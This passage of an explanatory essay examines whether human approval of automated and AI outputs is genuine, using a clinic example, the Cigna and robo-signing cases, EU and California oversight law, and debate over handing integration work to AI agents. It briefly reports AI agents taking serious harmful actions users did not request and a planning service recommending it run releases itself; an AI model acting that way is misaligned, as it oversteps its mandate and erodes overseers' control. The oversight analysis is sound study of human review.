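To test whether a manager compares two outputs, the tester could add a privacy rule that deletes the phone number of anyone who hasn't booked for a year, and a reporting change that builds this autumn's flu reminders from the phone numbers of last autumn's patients. Each change passes its own check, but together they drop every patient who came in for last autumn's vaccination more than a year ago and hasn't booked since. Both outputs need to be correct when read alone, because a manager could catch an ordinary seeded error in one without comparing it with the other.

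Faults within single outputs and conflicts between outputs need separate scores. If a manager catches 18 of 20 faults but only two of ten conflicts, a combined score of 67% hides the fact that she misses most conflicts. Two out of ten is a rough measurement, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 51%, but it is enough reason to investigate further.

Her catch rate also depends on whether both halves of a conflict reached her. Suppose the clinic seeds 20 conflicts, she sees both halves of eight, and she recognizes four. Her catch rate is 20% overall and 50% for the conflicts she had a chance to notice. More practice could help with the four she saw and missed. For the other 12, the clinic has to change which outputs it shows her together.

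Conflicts take more work to prepare than single faults, because the tester has to understand both services and run them together in a separate copy of the booking system. When two aims conflict, the tester can score whether the manager noticed that one was being met at the other's expense and made a choice, but not the choice itself. Testers can also seed only the conflicts they have thought of. A tester who knows that privacy and reporting share patients' names will test that connection, but has probably also warned the manager about it.

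### Second reviews and explanations

A blind second review can find faults that nobody thought to seed. Another competent person reviews a random sample of outputs in their original form, without seeing the manager's decision or the service's pass mark. The sample has to include outputs the manager rejected as well as those she approved.

Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a related way to supervise machines, in which a person gets involved in each decision with only a small probability. One person can then oversee many machines and spend minutes or hours on a decision that a machine made in seconds. The second reviewer at the clinic should likewise spend an hour on each of a few outputs, which could reveal faults that the manager never had time to find. Another nine-minute check would probably miss much of what the first one missed.

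The useful measure is the share of the second reviewer's confirmed faults that the manager had also stopped. If the second reviewer finds ten faults and the manager had stopped eight of them, her estimated catch rate is 80%. How often the two reviewers agree is nearly useless as a measure when most outputs are sound, because if each approved a random 98% without reading anything, they would still agree about 96% of the time.

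That estimate is too high if both people tend to miss the same things, perhaps because they trained together or relied on the same summary. The test is also slow. At a 2% fault rate, a random sample needs about 500 outputs to contain ten faults, and reviewing them at nine minutes each would take 75 hours. To test integration, the second reviewer should review a group of outputs that involve the same records instead of a random sample.

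The last test is to ask the manager to explain a decision and its main tradeoff. The clinic picks a few of her recent approvals at random and asks what each change does, what the clinic gave up by accepting it, and what would have made her refuse. If she approved the 90-day rule for patients' names, she should be able to say that it protects privacy but makes long-term follow-up harder. She could repeat an answer like "it brings us in line with policy" from the summary without understanding the rule.

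Asking a manager to explain the tradeoff behind an approval takes only a few minutes and tests how she weighs one aim against another, which the other tests mostly miss. It is also the easiest test to pass by talking well. People can make up good reasons for a decision after the fact, and an AI assistant can supply a manager with a polished tradeoff for every approval. Others may have excellent judgment but explain it badly. It helps to ask on the same day, without the summary on screen, and about something the summary left out. The questioner could also get a detail wrong on purpose, for example by asking "Why did you settle on 30 days?" when she approved a different period, and see whether she corrects it. A bad answer is a good reason to check her reading times and whether she catches seeded errors, but one good answer is only weak evidence that her approval is real.

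### Cigna's claim reviews

In 2023 the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system that Cigna, a large US health insurer, used to review claims. An algorithm compared each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for particular illnesses. When a claim didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

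At that rate, 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. A former Cigna doctor described signing batches: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

The time spent on each claim is almost enough on its own to show that the doctors' approval was nominal. Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records, and nobody can find a medical reason to pay a claim in 1.2 seconds without the file. A program that signed every denial would presumably have stopped about as many wrong ones. The reviewers were qualified doctors, so competence was the one condition clearly met, but they lacked usable evidence and time.

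Much of the design was meant to save money. Former executives told ProPublica that processing an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so it had made more sense to pay cheap claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, which is less than a full review of each claim would have cost.

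Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that saying the system let doctors reject claims without examining them was "incorrect". It added that the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. It declined to answer further questions or explain the figures in its spreadsheet. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, defended it by saying that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that checking each one by hand would be an "administrative hassle".

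Muney may be right about many of the claims. Nominal approval means that the person approving the results wouldn't have stopped the wrong ones, but the results may still be right. The share of wrong denials is unknown, and appeals can't reveal it, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. At that rate, about 285,000 of 300,000 denials would go unappealed.

According to a congressional letter to Cigna, which ProPublica later reported on, about 80% of denials of requests made before treatment were overturned. That figure is for another kind of claim, so it isn't the missing number. Two Cigna members also sued in California, according to The Hospitalist, alleging that the company had failed to review claims properly.

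One patient, Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying that his records showed no previous deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified. This is a single case, which reporters chose because it went wrong, but it illustrates why a second reviewer should be independent of the first.

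### Robo-signing

In the fall of 2010, several US mortgage companies came under investigation for how they signed foreclosure papers. *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* (Carpenter, 2010), a report for Congress, describes robo-signing as a small number of people signing a large number of affidavits and other legal documents. Courts relied on these affidavits, which are sworn written statements, when deciding whether a lender could take someone's home.

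The best-known signer was Jeffrey Stephan, who led a team of 14 at GMAC Mortgage. In the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month and that about 400 new requests arrived each day. Outside lawyers wrote the documents and supplied the figures. His staff printed them and stamped his name, and he signed. A notary, who is supposed to witness the signature, completed the papers afterward without him present.

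At 400 documents in an eight-hour day, he had an average of 72 seconds for each. He estimated, "off the top of my head", that an affidavit supporting a request for judgment without a trial took him five to ten minutes. The 400 also included deeds and other papers, so his estimate isn't impossible. But if even 50 were such affidavits and each took five minutes, he would have had about 39 seconds for each of the others.

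The lawyer questioning Stephan was in effect giving him the explanation test under oath. Stephan didn't remember signing the affidavit in front of him. He said he compared the balance, interest, late charges and escrow with the company's computer records, and looked at the borrower's name and his own authority to sign. He didn't read every paragraph or check that the exhibits were attached, although by signing he attested that a true copy of the loan note was. He agreed that he didn't know whether anything in an affidavit was true apart from the amounts and the due date.

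ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* summarizes his testimony as an admission that neither he nor his team verified the information, but in the transcript he insisted that he checked the numbers on every such affidavit. If so, his approval may have been a real check for a wrong balance but nominal for a missing document or a false statement about who owned the loan. He had received three days of training for the job, his pay didn't depend on how much he signed, and he believed he was following company policy.

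ProPublica reported that signers at other companies also relied on somebody else's check. Erica Johnson-Seck of OneWest Bank spent "not more than 30 seconds" on each document and left the vetting to a contractor. Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase testified that she had personal knowledge that her staff had personal knowledge. A Wells Fargo employee checked only the dates. A former assistant at a Florida law firm said that mistakes there went uncorrected because people assumed a judge wouldn't notice. A signature can do harm in such a chain if the next person takes it as a reason not to check the document.

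The banks promised to fix the procedures but maintained that they had not wrongfully foreclosed on or evicted anyone. "We're not evicting people who deserve to stay in their house," said Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer* (2010) reprints a statement from GMAC, which had suspended foreclosure actions in 23 states. The company said it had permanently modified more than 220,000 loans since 2008 and foreclosed only after many months of missed payments.

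These replies defend the results but not the signatures. Most of the borrowers had probably stopped paying. But even if 99.9% of the documents were accurate, a person signing 7,000 a month would sign about seven false ones, and checking only the figures would catch only those with a wrong figure. Some problems did not involve wrong figures. ProPublica later obtained a GMAC document about a mortgage that a defunct lender had never assigned to the company. An employee proposed filing a sworn statement that the assignment had existed but had been lost. It is unclear whether GMAC ever gave a court such a statement, but every figure in it could have matched the computer records.

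## What the law asks of the person who approves

US courts required sworn signatures on foreclosure papers, and the robo-signers supplied them. Three newer laws (the EU's AI Act, its data-protection law and a 2026 California law on firing) require a person to take part in certain automated decisions, but none sets a minimum review time or a share of faults that the reviewer must catch. Most of the clinic's releases would fall outside all three, because a booking system probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act and few changes to it decide anything important about a particular person. The clinic's manager can still use the laws as a guide to what legislators and judges count as real review.

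### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's oversight rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed these rules shortly before they were due to start in August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products (Council of the EU, 2026).

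The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies that provide high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be "enabled" to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

A provider could arguably satisfy much of this with a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button. Awareness of the bias is probably a weak remedy, since even experts grow complacent about machines they monitor. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether requiring awareness is enough and criticize how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the bias between providers and deployers, the organizations that use the systems.

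The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. Deployers remain free to organize their own resources, so the Act lets an employer decide how many outputs one person reviews. The text doesn't mention time, though a regulator could reasonably argue that support includes enough of it.

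The most concrete rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. If each reviewer independently catches 70% of false matches, together they catch 91%. If both approve every match without checking it, they catch none, even though the deployer has obtained two confirmations.

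Article 15 of the Act requires providers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the Act has no similar requirement to measure how well the person overseeing the system catches its mistakes.

The Omnibus also weakened a more general duty on AI literacy, which covers all AI systems and would therefore apply to a clinic in the EU. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) explains that organizations previously had to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now have to support its development without guaranteeing any specific level.

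A lot will depend on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. Many organizations aren't ready for even the checklists. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams asked to document their human oversight often point to an organizational chart.

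### Token involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorized by law. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

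Under the EU data-protection regulators' *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), a company can't avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "approve" at the end. The guidelines require meaningful oversight, more than a "token gesture", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the machine's result without any actual influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated. By this standard, signing denials in batches, as the Cigna doctors did, wouldn't count as human involvement.

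This comes much closer to testing for nominal approval than Article 14 does, because it covers the reviewer's influence on the outcome as well as her powers. But the guidelines aren't binding law, and they set no numerical threshold for time or influence.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case (2023). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay. A woman refused a loan asked the agency how it had scored her. It gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score can be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores. If only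 the lender's final step had counted as the decision, the applicant would have had little protection, since the lender probably couldn't explain the score.

An organization therefore can't escape Article 22 just by placing a person after the machine. But the court didn't specify how much reliance is too much. Heavy reliance, like a low override rate, doesn't by itself make approval nominal, because a loan officer who nearly always follows an accurate score may still be examining every file carefully.

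Article 22 may change, but the existing article applies until the member states and the European Parliament agree. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it, and EDRi (2026), a digital-rights campaign group, objects that the new wording would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A later draft by the member states appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In October 2026 the member states agreed on a position for the wider GDPR amendments, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations still have to wait for the European Parliament.

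### California's rule on firing

From 1 July 2027, California's Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, will bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. He had vetoed a broader bill the year before, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*).

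If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) lets the reviewer use either the data behind the system's output or other information, such as personnel files and interviews. If she can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that a person reviewed the decision.

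Which evidence the reviewer checks could make a large difference. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent, though his personnel file shows that he is on protected leave. A reviewer who opens the file will find the mistake, but one who checks only the timecards will see the same absences and may corroborate the flag. Firing him might break other laws on leave, but the second reviewer would still have done the kind of review the bill appears to allow.

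The California law is stronger than the EU rules in one respect, because it specifies what happens if the reviewer refuses. Once someone shows that an employer used such a system in a disciplinary case, the employer must also prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. But the law sets no minimum qualifications for the reviewer and, as the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) notes, doesn't define "primarily relies".

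The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $50, the penalty alone makes skipping it unprofitable only if more than one in ten skipped reviews leads to a fine. Public prosecutors can seek much more in court, so the total deterrent is probably larger.

| Rule | Time for a review | Competence | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No minimum | "Necessary" competence and training, with no defined level | Oversight must be effective, but with no required catch rate |
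| GDPR, Article 22 and guidelines | No minimum | Competence and authority to change the decision, in the guidelines | The reviewer must have actual influence, with no measure of it |
| California, SB 947 | No minimum | None stated | The employer can't use an output the reviewer can't corroborate, but nobody has to count missed errors |

### Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by algorithms, some required that a person be free to override the algorithm, and others tried to make human involvement meaningful, for example by requiring the person to understand the system.

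His first objection is that people generally can't do what these policies ask of them. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and often judge an algorithm's accuracy poorly even when they receive an explanation. His second objection, which follows from the first, is that officials may adopt an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected because they believe a person will catch its mistakes. When the algorithm fails, both the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

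In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a score from a secret commercial formula that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The court required written warnings about the score and held that the score could not determine the sentence. It allowed the tool partly because judges kept their discretion, although nobody had shown that judges could recognize a wrong score.

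Whether a mandate does more harm than good depends on what would happen without it. Let *r* be the probability that an organization would use the system even without human review, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *E* the number of wrong decisions the system makes in a year. Suppose that a promise of human review guarantees that the system goes into use. Expected wrong decisions are then *rE* without the mandate and (1 − *c*)*E* with it, so the mandate reduces them only if

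*r* > 1 − *c*.

With a catch rate of 70%, the mandate helps if the system had more than a 30% chance of going into use without it. With a catch rate of 20%, that chance has to exceed 80%. If approval is nominal, the catch rate *c* is close to zero, so the mandate barely reduces wrong decisions and may help a bad system into use. The calculation understates the mandate's net benefit in one way, because it assumes that no wrong decisions occur if the organization rejects the system, when people who decide without an algorithm also make many mistakes.

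Green would move the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide empirical evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval.

There is still a good case for mandates. The Cigna doctors and the robo-signers failed at their task, but if no signature had been required, there would have been nobody to question about how the decisions were made. A mandate also gives a conscientious reviewer a rule to cite when a director wants her to hurry, and gives the person affected someone to appeal to. Even a weak reviewer can catch obvious errors, such as a warning letter addressed to someone who left the company a year ago. Courts can also interpret vague wording more strictly over time, as the SCHUFA judgment shows.

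These are reasons to keep human review, but they don't answer Green's complaint that nobody has to show it works. Naito also points out that Article 14 presupposes reviewers with enough capacity to examine what they approve. It would make sense to keep the mandates and add Green's evidence requirement, at least where mistakes are serious. Green's proposal concerns governments, and full public approval would be excessive for a clinic's booking system. Evidence also takes time to collect, so a small organization could start with fewer outputs while it measures whether review works.

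### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that a person working with an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having little control over it. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this danger. The person protects the reputation of the system and those who built it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

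One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve was closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only whether the system had sent power to open the valve. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The operators believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back its emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

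The presidential commission's investigation found that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident. The commission also criticized their training, their procedures, the control room's design, and the failure of the companies and the regulator to learn from earlier incidents. A similar valve had stuck open at another plant 18 months before. The operators did make a mistake, so they weren't simply scapegoats, but stopping at "operator error" would have left the misleading light in place.

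The eight pass marks that the clinic's manager gets from her services are like those lights. Suppose the director doubles output from 40 to 80 items a day, gives her no extra time and still wants her signature on each. After an hour of fitting, she has time to check 33 items fully. If she does, she signs the other 47 unread. If faults are spread evenly and she catches 70% of those in the items she checks, about 83% of the faults that get through will be in items she signed without reading.

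If the pricing service then charges 200 patients twice, the log will list her as the approver. It won't show that the director set the volume or that the vendor's test never covered repeat bookings. Under the three laws above, formal penalties fall mainly on organizations, which gives her some protection. But a clinic can still dismiss her, and a newspaper can name her.

She bears some of the blame if she signs unread outputs without telling anyone, since the director may honestly believe that she is checking them. It would be fairer to ask what she lacked and who could have provided it. The fault is largely hers if she had nine minutes and spent them on her phone, but the director bears most of the responsibility if she reported that she could check only 33 outputs and he told her to sign 80.

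### What the organization should record

Ordinary logs help reconstruct what happened. Alexander Feick, a vice president at the security company eSentire, says in ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* that a company should be able to trace the evidence an agent used, what it changed, who approved the result and which controls applied. But such a log could be complete for all 80 outputs and still not show whether the manager had any chance of stopping a bad one. The clinic therefore needs a second, shorter record about the approval itself.

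| What to record | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Review capacity | 80 outputs arrive a day; the manager can fully check 25 at an 80% load, after an hour of fitting |
| Measured catch rate | 14 of 20 seeded faults in fully checked outputs; 2 of 10 seeded conflicts |
| Refusals and their consequences | Manager held the 12 May release over wrong phone numbers; director released it the next day; 30 patients missed reminders |
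| Who may stop the work | Manager or deputy, without asking anyone; previous version usable for 30 days; last practice stop in April |

The first row shows a problem before any patient is harmed, so the clinic can limit output or add reviewers. If it does neither, 55 outputs a day will go out without a full check. The director should sign for those, so that the manager signs only for her own work.

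The clinic should record the catch rate with its date, the number of tests and the kinds of fault tested, and measure it again when the services or the workload change substantially. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which is only about six weeks longer than the 20 weeks that a test with 20 seeded errors can take. If faults may take a year to surface, the clinic should keep its records longer than the Act requires.

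Anyone who overrules the manager's refusal should give a reason and sign in her place. The clinic should also record whether she lost a bonus or had to work the weekend because she refused, since either would discourage future refusals.

The person authorized to stop the work needs a way to do it when the vendor's help line is closed, such as on a Friday evening. A practice stop once or twice a year would show whether the old version still runs and whether the deputy knows the password.

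Organizations have a reason not to keep such a record. If a clinic measures a catch rate of 20%, a patient's lawyer could use that figure against it. A clinic that never measured can still produce a training certificate and a complete set of signatures. None of the three laws clearly removes this incentive, because none requires the measurement. Green's evidence requirement would, because an organization without a figure would have to explain why it had none.

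## Deciding whether AI should take over the integrating work

The clinic's director could avoid the backlog, the tests and the awkward records by giving the manager's work to a ninth service. It would plan each release, combine the other services' outputs and put the result into use. Releases would come sooner, and the manager could do other work. Whether this is wise depends on which faults the manager stops now, which ones the ninth service would stop, and who bears the consequences of the faults that get through. If competitors have already made the change, the director may have little time to find out.

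### Why tools tend to become agents

A tool AI supplies information for people to act on, while an agent AI acts by itself. In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tools as the safer default. His example was Google Maps, which displays a good route but doesn't drive the car. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people won't stick to such tools, because agents are worth more to them.

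His economic argument applies Amdahl's law to the person in charge. If she accounts for half of the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the software can never make the system more than twice as fast while she stays in that role. A rival with no human in that role will get to the profitable trades first. As the AI gets faster, her share of the remaining delay grows, and so does the gain from removing her. Eventually, replacing her may be profitable even if the AI is worse in several respects, as long as it is much faster or cheaper.

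The person may also make the results worse. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters won by letting the program do most of the playing and choosing well among its suggestions. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

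The chess players' experience is a problem for Drexler's picture of a decision maker who picks from a menu of excellent options, because they had such a menu and choosing from it became a handicap. But chess players all want to win, so we can judge a player's choice and the program's by the same standard. When the clinic's manager chooses between shorter data retention and follow-up calls, she is partly deciding what the clinic is trying to achieve. Chess is therefore poor evidence about whether to hand that choice to AI, though it is good evidence about handing over checks for technical faults.

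Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to collect, how long to work on a problem and which software to consult will usually learn more than one that is given fixed material. An agent can also limit itself to giving advice, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool everywhere, and better wherever acting helps. This is plausible, but the agent first has to learn where acting does harm, and at the clinic its mistakes would harm patients while it learned. The argument also assumes that somebody has already stated the goal correctly.

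*Tools want to become agents* makes the related point that a tool looking for the best plan within its owner's resources will find that it is itself one of the most useful of them. If the director asks a planning service how to speed up releases, the service may well recommend that it run them itself. The recommendation could be correct, but he would be unwise to rely on it alone.

Gwern accepts that laws, unusual situations, and fear of rare or simultaneous failures may slow the change, but he thinks the pressure will always be there. He is probably right about the direction. He doesn't estimate how fast the change will happen, though, which matters because a clinic with ten years to prepare is in a much better position than one with six months.

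### Ngo's dilemma

Ngo's main objection to Drexler in *Comments on CAIS* is that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

The clinic's services are weak and each is narrow enough to understand, so the manager spends an hour a day fitting their outputs together. Ngo doubts that many complex tasks divide cleanly. While writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he went, and he doesn't see how separate services for understanding and for writing could share that work. He adds that merging services that need the same abilities may be more efficient. Requiring people to understand every part and every connection would also be a serious handicap if systems can learn better arrangements by themselves.

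An AI service that could combine other services for unfamiliar tasks would need a broad understanding of the world, and very long episodes to carry out and monitor complicated plans. Such a service looks a lot like the agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. If companies also remove people for efficiency, as in Ngo's example of the redundant chief executive, the whole system could end up with a goal like "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

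Drexler can reply that the overseer may itself consist of bounded services that separately plan, assign and monitor. Ngo guessed that Drexler would say this, and thought the real disagreement would then be about how well a divided overseer could compete. The coding experiments by Mediratta and colleagues support Ngo so far. One agent given two clashing requests did far better than two agents given one request each. The gap nearly closed when both agents received both requests, but this left the work hardly divided.

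A company could also skip the careful design and connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, with access to the internet for anything else they need. It isn't obvious what would stop the company. Drexler argues that a general agent is more complex than a collection of services, because it has to integrate everything into one autonomous system that modifies itself, but that doesn't show that connecting two finished services is difficult.

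A better reply is that the connected pair would differ from the agent people fear. Nobody has trained the pair as a whole to pursue one long-term goal, so its behavior depends on what someone asks the planner to do. The two halves are also connected by a written plan, which a person can read, or a model of human approval can screen, before anything happens. A single opaque agent may have no such plan to inspect. This is an advantage only if somebody examines the plan. If the manager approves every plan within 20 seconds, the pair works in practice like the single agent.

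Drexler's position depends more on whether people will have good enough reasons to keep making the important decisions themselves than on whether anyone will build agents. He doesn't claim that nobody will, and in a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he describes the importance of concerns about agents as "assumed, not debated".

### Where delay is affordable

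His main reason is that strategic decisions can usually wait. This reasoning works well for rare decisions with ambiguous criteria. If the manager takes two days to set the clinic's priorities for the next quarter, the delay hardly matters, because the work that follows takes three months.

Current AI also seems to be weakest at this kind of decision. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgment about which goals to choose. The company compares this with how its employees progress from fixing a button someone else found broken, to investigating why a network is slow, to deciding what a team should build next quarter. This is a developer's description of its own model, and the gaps may close. If they do, people will no longer be better at choosing goals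 and will need to defend their strategic role on the basis of their authority.

Most integration is more time-sensitive than setting those quarterly priorities. The manager receives 40 outputs a day, each minute she spends on one delays the rest, and a competitor that saves those minutes will release sooner. Drexler's argument is therefore a much weaker reason to leave this work with her.

Small operational decisions can also add up to a strategic one. Suppose the ninth service settles 30 minor conflicts between privacy and reporting in a year, each time by keeping slightly more data so that a report passes its test. None would have seemed worth the director's attention, but together they give the clinic a new privacy policy that nobody chose. To keep his authority over the policy, the director has to review the combined effect now and then and be able to reverse it.

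### The break-even rule

A simple rule covers the financial side of the decision. Let *S* be the saving on each output, *d* the added error rate (the share of outputs that go out with a serious fault after the change, minus the share before it) and *L* the average loss from each such fault. Handing over the work pays when

*S* > *dL*.

For example, the manager spends fifteen minutes on each of the eight exceptions she checks each day. That time costs $20, and having each change ready sooner is worth another $40, so *S* is $60 per exception. One in a hundred exceptions has a serious fault. She stops half of these, and the ninth service would stop none, so *d* is 0.5 percentage points. The break-even loss is 60/0.005 = $12,000, so the clinic saves money by removing her only if a serious fault costs less than that on average.

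The rule also explains why there is so much pressure to hand over operational work. Eight exceptions a day over 250 working days make 2,000 a year, so handing them over saves $120,000. Setting priorities might take $1,000 of her time, four times a year, so handing that over saves only $4,000, and one bad choice could easily cost more.

The added error rate can be negative. If the ninth service stopped 80% of the serious faults, compared with her 50%, fewer would get through, and handing over the checks would be worthwhile however large or small the loss. Similarly, in the later years of advanced chess, where people played with computer help, leaving the moves to the computer reduced errors.

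The calculation changes misleadingly as her approval becomes nominal. In the figures below, the saving stays at $60 and the ninth service is assumed to stop nothing.

| Share of serious faults the manager stops | Added error rate without her | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 points | $12,000 |
| 10% | 0.1 points | $60,000 |
| 1% | 0.01 points | $600,000 |
| 0% | None | No loss is large enough |

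On the figures in the last row, she adds cost and no benefit. But the director has compared only nominal approval with no check at all. If a serious fault costs $20,000, the expected loss with nobody checking is $200 for each exception. With nominal approval it is still $200, plus perhaps $10 for her time. With a real check it is $100, plus $60 for the check. Removing the nominal reviewer therefore saves $10 on each exception, while giving her the time and evidence to check properly saves $50. A director who has already overloaded her can easily miss the larger saving.

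### When the approval record measures inattention

To estimate the added error rate, the director will probably look at the manager's record. A high approval rate could come from an alert reviewer who finds little to correct or from one who reads nothing. If she approved 990 of the last 1,000 exceptions, the director may therefore be mistaken to conclude that she would rarely have changed anything and that the services can be trusted.

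Most of the commands that Claude Code asks permission to run are harmless, so the 97% approval rate isn't enough by itself to show that many users click through by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign of this. The company's test with planted dangerous commands is much better evidence, because its designers knew the right answer. Testers stopped about 17% of the planted commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Approvals became more frequent as people paid less attention, so an employer who looked only at the approval rate could mistake the change for growing confidence in the agent.

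An AI that replaces the manager can also learn her error. Suppose the clinic trains the ninth service to predict her decisions, and she has approved ten faulty exceptions without reading them. The service learns to approve such outputs, and a test against her record counts those approvals as correct. Drexler's models of human approval have the same weakness if they learn from approvals given without thought.

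The clinic should instead give the same seeded errors to the manager and the ninth service. Anthropic ran this kind of test by giving its classifier and its testers the same commands, and the classifier stopped far more of them. That is a good reason to hand over checks for single dangerous commands to a classifier. It doesn't show that a classifier would detect a conflict between a privacy rule and a patient list, so the clinic would need a separate test with seeded conflicts.

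Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those where the classifier made the decisions. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own settings and may have used them for different work, and because another AI model graded the harm.

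### Losses that other people pay

The rule gives the right answer for the clinic only if *L* includes the whole loss. Suppose an average serious fault costs $30,000, of which the clinic pays $8,000 in refunds and repairs and patients bear the rest. If the change raises the error rate by 0.5 percentage points, extra faults cost the clinic $40 per exception and the change saves it $60, so it comes out $20 ahead. Counting patients' losses too, the change costs $150 and saves $60, so a director who correctly applies the rule to the clinic's losses alone would make a bad decision for his patients.

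The gap is widest for disasters. A company with $5 million can't pay for $500 million of damage, so it leaves most of that loss out of its calculation. Liability rules and compulsory insurance can make it count some of the rest, but an insurer needs some idea of how likely the disaster is.

Even a director who means to count everything will have trouble estimating *L* from experience. If 99% of serious faults cost $1,000 and 1% cost $2 million, the average is about $21,000, well above the break-even loss of $12,000. But if a clinic has had 50 serious faults, there is about a 60% chance that none of them cost $2 million. The average in its records would then be $1,000, and it would remove the manager.

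Using the same AI integrator at many organizations also creates a risk that they will all fail at once. Managers at a thousand clinics make different mistakes on different days, but one faulty update to a shared service could affect all their patients on the same morning, and each clinic would see only its own part of the loss.

### From approving actions to setting goals

Organizations usually hand over the work gradually. People tend to start by approving each action, then move to approving only exceptions, then to auditing finished work, and finally to just setting goals.

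| Step | What the person does | What she can still stop |
|---|---|---|
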